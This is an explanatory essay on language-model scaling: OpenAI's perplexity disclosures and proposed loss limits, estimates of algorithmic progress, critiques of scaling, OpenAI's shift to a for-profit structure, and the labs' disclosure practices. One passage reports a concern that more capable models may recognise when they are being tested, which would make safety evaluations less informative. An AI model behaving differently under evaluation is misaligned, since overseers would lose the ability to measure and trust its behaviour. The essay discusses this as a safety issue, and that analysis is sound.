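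| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Unnamed model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity is e^0.99, or about 2.69, and the perplexity of the model with a loss of 0.76 is about 2.14, so the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token has risen from 37% to 47%. Both losses are far lower than the 1.76 that the 2020 scaling law predicted for GPT-3, but that law was for web text, and code is more predictable.

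Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and later training as a way of drawing them out. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting one solution after another. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss.

The losses fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. The figures show that pretraining was still improving. But he relates the losses to dates and abilities, not to training compute, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI's models stayed on a scaling law.

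The models' losses help with the dispute over 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), on his blog thezvi, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, which had a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. It predicted text better, even though it disappointed as a product. The loss began to fall steadily again with GPT-5.3. This pattern fits a temporary shortage of chips better than a permanent end to the gains from pretraining, although better methods could also have produced the fall.

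### What the loss figures leave out

The same flat stretch is a serious objection to using loss as the main measure of progress, because it suggests that a lab could make its models much more capable without reducing their loss. OpenAI's products improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of that progress came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

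Loss on code is also a narrow test. If OpenAI put more code into its training text over these years, some of the fall in loss may reflect that change rather than general improvement, as in Lourie and colleagues' comparison of C4 and RedPajama. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given what they trained on, their loss on code is a poor measure of their general ability. He chose code because OpenAI relies on that measure most.

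A change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, makes it harder to compare losses over time. If a passage has a total loss of 90, its average loss per token is 0.90 when it is divided into 100 tokens and 1.00 when it is divided into 90, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser divides code into fewer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate progress after GPT-4, which would account for part of the flat stretch.

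*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, corrected the scores of several model families for their tokenisers, which changed the perplexities by anywhere from 0% to more than 20%. A 20% change in perplexity is about 0.18 in log-perplexity, more than the fall from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model. The families came from different companies, so a change of tokeniser within one company may matter less.

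Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this view, doubts it but considers it possible because OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

The curve is even harder to interpret because the lowest possible loss on this code is unknown. If that floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the reducible loss left after GPT-4, but if it were 0.3, only about a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability near the floor. He may be right, but nobody can test this without knowing where the floor is.

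Mowshowitz also asks how much the lower loss contributed to the jump in mathematics. OpenAI was improving many things at once, and a chart of successive models can't separate their effects. A better test would apply the same RL to base models with different losses and compare the results.

### The proposed limits and the replies

Pachocki published the losses to propose that labs limit them. He expects models to gain further major abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what those abilities will be. He expects models at that level to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make safety tests less informative. He also thinks AI might produce a rush of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for research on monitoring to keep up.

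Pachocki therefore wants labs to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before going past it. One possible condition is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He acknowledges that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

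The plan lacks the details needed to enforce it. Pachocki named no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A limit on pretraining loss would also leave labs free to keep improving models through RL and longer reasoning.

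Microsoft was the first to respond with its own score. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, said that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because OpenAI had given Microsoft access to the text and the two companies use the same tokeniser. MAI-2 Base is probably the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft pretrained on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' longest RL run used less than 1% as many GPU-hours on the same type of chip.

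Suleyman called this access a special case. For wider comparisons he suggested bits per byte, which is a model's total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. This removes the direct effect of the tokeniser, but labs would still need a test text that all of them could use and none had trained on.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

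Microsoft is the only major lab known to have followed OpenAI by the end of November. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same lab. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and he noted that securities law might make releasing such figures risky before the company's quiet period ended on 14 December.

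## How much progress comes from scale and how much from better methods

Pachocki credited the 2026 fall in OpenAI's losses to research as well as compute, but did not say how much each contributed. Researchers who try to separate the two measure algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a new method reaches the same level as an old one with a third of the compute. A lab that uses 10^25 operations with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25, the number of operations the old method would have needed for the same result. If the lab also doubles its actual compute, its effective compute rises to 6 × 10^25.

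### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Labs improve their methods and buy more chips at the same time, so it is rarely clear which of the two made a model better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Tree Bank. They fitted a version of DeepMind's formula in which each parameter and each training token becomes more valuable by a fixed percentage every year. That percentage measures the improvement that size and data cannot explain.

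"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. From 2014 to 2023 this compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times, while the compute that labs used grew about a millionfold. The paper also estimated how much each factor contributed to the fall in perplexity, averaging over the different orders in which the factors could be added. Scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and for 93% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

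*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by Epoch AI researchers, measures progress with a single capability score derived from 38 benchmarks instead of with loss. To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each a family of four trained with the same recipe. The score rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, better methods added about 0.297 points a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a lab would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

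The estimated gain from better methods depends heavily on which Llama family is used to measure the effect of extra compute. The estimate is a factor of 4 a year with Llama 2 and a factor of 20 with Llama 3.1. Extra compute raised the score less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the progress is attributed to better methods.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures a different quantity, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Results for single scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so neither summary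 figure is precise.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute needed for a given loss | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute needed for a given capability score, frontier models | about 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI (2025) | Compute needed to match an earlier model's score | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times |

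The first range comes from the conference version of Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, which gives a halving time of 2 to 22 months. The last is Scher's forecast for the following year, with a central guess of 20 times.

### Why the estimates differ

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its larger teacher model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and the first lab to reach a new ability has no such teacher to learn from.

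*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also reports that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. At the frontier, however, most of the progress came from an almost 5,000-fold increase in compute, while methods shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5.

Some of the catch-up gain may also be illusory. In a discussion of Scher's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks or trained on their questions. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate of the catch-up gain. He had first suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the objection after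 Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold.

The estimated growth rate also depends on statistical assumptions. Ho and colleagues' 2024 model assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, but the "Secret Sauce" study found differences of up to 61 times between developers. According to an Epoch AI article by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The co-author accepts that this objection is potentially devastating. He guesses that the rate, including training after pretraining, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

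He also considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name, because the estimates count better training data as a better method. Labs have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and this change may account for much of the measured gain. None of the estimates can separate the effect of better data from the effect of using the same data better.

### Gains that appear only at scale

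Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They swapped the components of a small modern transformer one at a time for alternatives, mostly older ones. The components were the activation function (a simple operation applied to the network's internal values), the way the model represents word order, the normalisation that keeps internal values in a stable range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser.

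Most of these changes less than doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, would give a total improvement of 21.7 times. The complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM because the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total was about 76 times.

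The researchers found most of the missing gain by varying scale. Some methods save the same fraction of compute at every budget, while others change how steeply loss falls as compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the loss above the floor with an old method and 20% with a new one, and both start from the same loss. Without any further invention, the new method is about 13 times as efficient as the old after one tenfold increase, 170 times after two, and 2,300 times after three.

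The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale when Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. However, removing four of the improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed how fast the loss fell as compute increased.

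They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by OpenAI's 2020 advice | 352 times |
| From OpenAI's split of compute to DeepMind's | 3.7 times |
| All the improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes, whose value grows with scale, make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. The total would have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000, and better data or smaller innovations might account for the difference.

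The exact numbers are unreliable. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 result extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain even when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

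This qualifies the 2017 finding by Hestness and colleagues that a better design moved the error curve down without changing its slope. Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested had the same effect, but the transformer seems to be a very important exception.

### Scale and ideas together

If these results are roughly right, no single number gives the share of progress due to scale, because the transformer's advantage grew with model size. It was a factor of about 8 in a tiny model and perhaps several hundred in a large one, and spending on compute produced the difference. The same spending on LSTMs would have produced much less progress. The results fit Sutton's argument that the winning methods are those that make good use of more computation.

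The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A lab can therefore appear to improve its methods every year when it is only running the same method at a larger scale.

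Better methods have also done less for developers with little compute. For a training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought a gain of only about 20 times over the decade, less than the 32 times they attribute to better hardware. When a lab publishes such a method, readers who can afford large training runs gain the most.

Compute also helps labs recognise which ideas are good. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many methods that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones.

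Scale-dependence doesn't explain all of the progress, however. Epoch AI's article on software progress notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily than an old method applied at a larger scale.

### Hooker on compute and performance

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questioned rules that single out models trained with more than a set amount of compute, because she considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and changeable. The efficiency estimates support her. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a developer could use 10^25 operations next year to match a model trained with 10^26 this year, and so avoid a threshold between the two.

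In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she extended the argument to performance. Her main evidence, as Dubach relays it in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, is that small recent models regularly beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and that results on actual tasks are often inconsistent.

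Hooker is right that scale often fails to predict performance on individual tasks, as the finding that only 39% of them scaled predictably suggests. Her comparisons of model size are weaker evidence, partly because parameter count does not measure compute, as Chinchilla showed by outperforming the larger Gopher. The comparisons also set newer methods against older ones. They show that a given ability comes to require less compute over time, but more compute could still give the best results at any one time.

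She disputes the claim that useful abilities improve with scale, but her criticism does not affect the scaling laws for loss. The new abilities of OpenAI's 2026 models are evidence that the link between scale and ability has not broken down in general at the frontier, but without figures for training compute, it is unclear how much of the gain came from scale.

### Sutskever and the return to research

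Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave criticism of scaling more weight because he had helped lead the move to it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling, he said, because more data and compute would reliably give a better model, while research might produce nothing. But text for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the most basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

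Sutskever also argued that testing a new idea does not require the largest computers. The original transformer experiments used at most 64 chips from 2017, equivalent to about two modern ones. Patel replied that the transformer won people over only as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, so he has a commercial interest in the view that ideas matter more than compute. He said he had ideas about why people generalise better but would not discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge them.

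The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports a correction Sutskever made two days after its original article, as many readers had taken his interview as an announcement that scaling was over. He said that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. So he rejects only the boldest claim, that scaling up roughly present methods is enough for human-level intelligence. The progress of 2026 is consistent with his prediction of continued improvement but hardly tests his claim that something is missing, because a model can solve open mathematics problems and still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

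The dispute is partly about what counts as scaling. Sutskever was unsure whether the word fits a lab that has found a more productive way to use its compute. Beren Millidge (2026) observes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that the industry has applied the term in turn to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. If every new use of compute is scaling, no return to research could be evidence against the hypothesis.

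### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that language models are not the path to human-level intelligence. In the interview, Sutskever recalled one of LeCun's arguments, that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice. An AI system needs far more, which suggests that people learn in a way that current training does not reproduce.

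Evolution might explain why people learn to drive so efficiently, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years and children may inherit much of what driving requires. Sutskever thought this could not be the whole explanation, because people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. The two critics' arguments support each other here, but LeCun regards the whole approach as the wrong starting point, while Sutskever expects present methods to keep improving.

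LeCun's target is again the strongest version of the hypothesis, and he could be right even if every scaling law for loss held exactly. The solutions to open mathematics problems in 2026 are evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence about driving or household work, where a program cannot check each answer and there are fewer examples to learn from than there is text on the internet. His view is also nearly as hard to refute as the one he attacks, because the strongest systems already combine text prediction with reinforcement learning. If a later system reached human level, people would disagree about whether it was still a language model.

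## How OpenAI's need for compute changed the organisation

Sutskever came to think that progress depended mainly on compute only after OpenAI was founded. In February 2016, two months after the founding, he wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that large clusters of computers were useful but mattered less than good ideas. By June 2017 he credited 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI was then a non-profit funded by donations. Less than two years later it had set up a company to take money from investors.

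These emails are public because Musk later sued OpenAI. They are good evidence of what the founders wrote at the time, but each side released documents that helped its case, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the founders' correspondence.

### The promise to publish and its limits

In its founding statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, had committed $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

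The statement encouraged publication without requiring it, and did not mention trained weights or data. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website has "as possible", without "safely".

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders discussed limits on openness before they announced OpenAI. In June 2015, Altman expected an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source and which to withhold. Three weeks before the announcement, he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

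In January 2016, someone sent Musk an essay arguing that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that the essay was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly becomes vastly more capable. He argued that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI, so OpenAI should become less open as AI came nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

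Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) released the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, but the main text of the post ended the quotation just before this remark. The remark suggests that early openness was partly a way to attract staff. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 a year plus some stock, while one of its researchers had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab. Promising freedom to publish cost nothing and appealed to the scientists OpenAI wanted.

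Sutskever wrote this email four years before OpenAI published its scaling laws and seven weeks before he ranked ideas above clusters. His reservations about openness therefore probably didn't come from a belief in scaling, although the danger he described did depend on someone having a great deal of hardware. The founders also didn't mean to keep these reservations entirely private. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine, saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better for OpenAI not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

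### From donations to investors

The non-profit never received most of the $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI's compute came with conditions from early on. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, provided that OpenAI tested some of Microsoft's software and promoted it to other developers. Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand for promotion.

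In June 2017, Sutskever explained why OpenAI needed much more hardware. Previously, a big cluster let a lab run many experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment much faster, so Google's extra machines gave it only a modest advantage and a university lab could compete. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so they could run an experiment 100 times as large in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the minimum cluster size a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

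A month later he proposed increasing OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He estimated that the hardware would cost at most $12 million, and running it for a year another $5 million to $6 million. OpenAI would still have had only a twentieth of the 100,000 chips he said Google Brain had. He thought spending would have to grow exponentially, but that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. In the same email he forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. His figures are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed than of what AGI would cost.

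In the same email, Sutskever also said he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up OpenAI was discussing merging with. Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit research and hardware business in 2018.

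OpenAI (2024) maintains in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk agreed to a for-profit and then demanded majority ownership, initial control and the post of chief executive. Musk's lawyers maintain that he insisted that any new entity support the non-profit's mission. The documents support parts of both accounts. Musk registered a company for the proposed for-profit in September 2017, but according to notes of a call that month, he was looking for a structure that was "essentially philanthropic". The talks collapsed a few days after the registration, when Sutskever and Brockman objected that his terms could give one man control of AGI.

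Besides the need for compute, the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influenced Brockman and Sutskever's decisions. They admitted this in their letter to Musk and Altman, and called the attitude wrong. Musk's lawyers later quoted Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want" the for-profit. OpenAI published longer passages from the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and argued that the two men would have accepted a non-profit that could raise enough money.

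Those longer passages make it less likely that an immediate shortage of compute forced the change. Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make it move faster "right now". The case for bringing in investors was based on a later need, which OpenAI put at $10 billion. Musk told Brockman that potential donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure.

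In a January 2018 email, Brockman reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. He still wanted to try to remain a non-profit and to keep other labs open by setting an example. Explaining why OpenAI did not count accepted conference papers, he wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". OpenAI could still keep its founding promise by publishing blog posts and code instead. Musk left the next month, after failing to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

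In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards instead. OpenAI also expected to need substantial resources, but it did not give commercial advantage as a reason to publish less in the Charter.

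### What the money bought

OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, under the control of the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In a 2022 message that it later released, OpenAI told Musk that it had seen "no alternative to a structure change given the amount of capital we needed". It added that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

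Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. The table compares what OpenAI's main funders received at each stage.

| Date | Money | What the funder received |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2015 | Roughly $135 million in donations | No financial return |
| September 2016 | $60 million of Microsoft compute for $10 million, as first proposed | Testing and promotion of its software, though Microsoft gave up the promotion |
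| March 2019 | First investments in the capped-profit company | Returns of up to 100 times the investment |
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | A capped return, the role of exclusive cloud provider and preferred status in commercialising the technology |
| October 2025 | Existing stakes converted into ordinary shares | About 27% of the company for Microsoft and 26% for the non-profit |

The Microsoft agreement gave OpenAI a new reason to keep its technology to itself. In 2019 OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for compute and would license some of its technology to cover the cost. A licence is worth less if anyone can download the technology. A month before it created the capped-profit company, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. After the Microsoft deal, it could withhold a model for safety, for revenue or for both.

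The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on returns. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that makes profits for its shareholders but must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit still controls it, and in January 2026 OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's total compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is 140 times Sutskever's highest estimate in 2017 of what the hardware needed to build AGI would cost, although the commitments also cover serving hundreds of millions of users.

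OpenAI's public language changed over the same years. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analysed 424 articles from OpenAI's website. Mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 13 in 2016 to 687 in 2024, though these are raw totals, so part of the rise may be because OpenAI published more. But in 2024, as Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, OpenAI cut the non-profit's official mission to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

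### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). OpenAI responded by releasing the 2016 email, which is strong evidence against any claim that the founders had agreed on permanent openness. The email is a weaker answer to the complaint about Microsoft, because Sutskever had argued for withholding dangerous science from everyone, which is different from licensing technology to one company.

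At the 2026 trial, Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken an understanding that it would remain a non-profit. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement existed and that the billions needed for compute had made a commercial structure necessary.

The court did not decide between these accounts or rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only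 the questions about timing.

Musk had only announced an appeal, despite The Decoder's headline. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, reports that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. US courts normally hear an appeal only once the whole case is over, so he had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which the court had not granted.

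The remaining claims concern competition. Musk and his company xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and by making exclusive arrangements for technology and compute. OpenAI disputes this and has brought its own claims. The judge expressed doubt about the competition claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. She appointed a mediator in July. This part of the case could reveal more about openness than the trial did, because it concerns what Microsoft received in exchange for supplying compute.

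### The gap between companies and universities

Sutskever's 2017 explanation of why universities had been able to compete with Google also implied that they would soon fall behind, and they did. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which includes models that are notable for reasons other than size, attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023.

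Based on the leaked figures for GPT-4's training, a university group with 100 of the same chips would need about 65 years to repeat the run. Such a group could not have checked the result by retraining the model, even if OpenAI had published its methods in full.

University researchers can still test claims about scaling on small models, as Porian and colleagues did with the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind. But they can't use small models to study abilities that appear only in much larger ones, or methods whose advantage grows with scale. For that, outsiders need a company to release its weights or give them access to the model. The growth in compute thus made outsiders more dependent on the labs' openness in the same years that OpenAI gained commercial reasons to limit it.

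## What the labs publish about their methods

Few outsiders can afford to retrain a frontier model, so most of what they know about one comes from what its maker publishes. OpenAI published most of the method for building GPT-3 in its 2020 paper, but almost none of the method for GPT-4 in its 2023 report. Google and Anthropic also restricted what they publish, although the evidence about Google comes largely from anonymous employees.

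### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in enough detail for a reader to check its size. They reported that the model, a transformer, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Each layer of this kind of transformer has about 12 × width² parameters, so GPT-3's layers have about 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion. The table of 50,257 vocabulary entries adds another 0.6 billion, which brings the total to about 175 billion, the figure OpenAI reported.

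They also gave the learning rate and the number of tokens per update, 3.2 million, which works out to roughly 94,000 updates for training on 300 billion tokens. They listed five sources of text and how heavily they used each. Wikipedia made up only 3% of the training examples, but training covered it 3.4 times. Training covered less than half of the filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But the team named only the type of graphics chip, not the number, and identified two of the five sources only as Books1 and Books2.

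Hoffmann and colleagues were about as open in 2022. They listed the differences between Chinchilla and Gopher and explained why they had made some of them. They even reported that a new optimiser overtook the old one only about 80% of the way through a run but finished well ahead. A rival who compared the two halfway through could easily have chosen the wrong one. DeepMind did not release MassiveText, its collection of training text, so readers could copy the design but not the data.

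| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | Chinchilla paper (2022) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion | Withheld |
| Layers and width | 96 and 12,288 | 80 and 8,192 | Withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | About the same as Gopher's | Withheld |
| Tokens per update | 3.2 million | 1.5 million, later 3 million | Withheld |
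| Chips | V100 | TPUv3 and TPUv4 | Withheld |
| Text sources | Five, with the share of each | MassiveText, with the share of each part | Public and licensed data, without details |

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token and then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It withheld other information, including further details of the training method and the type of chip used, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It did not specify which reason applied to which omission. The safety argument is more plausible for the training method than for the type of chip, since knowing the chip would hardly help anyone misuse AI.

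Most of the GPT-4 report concerns what the model can do, including forecasts of its loss and coding ability. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally entered the training data, and that it had deliberately trained on some of the practice questions for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. These disclosures are useful, but outsiders cannot check whether they are complete. OpenAI planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness.

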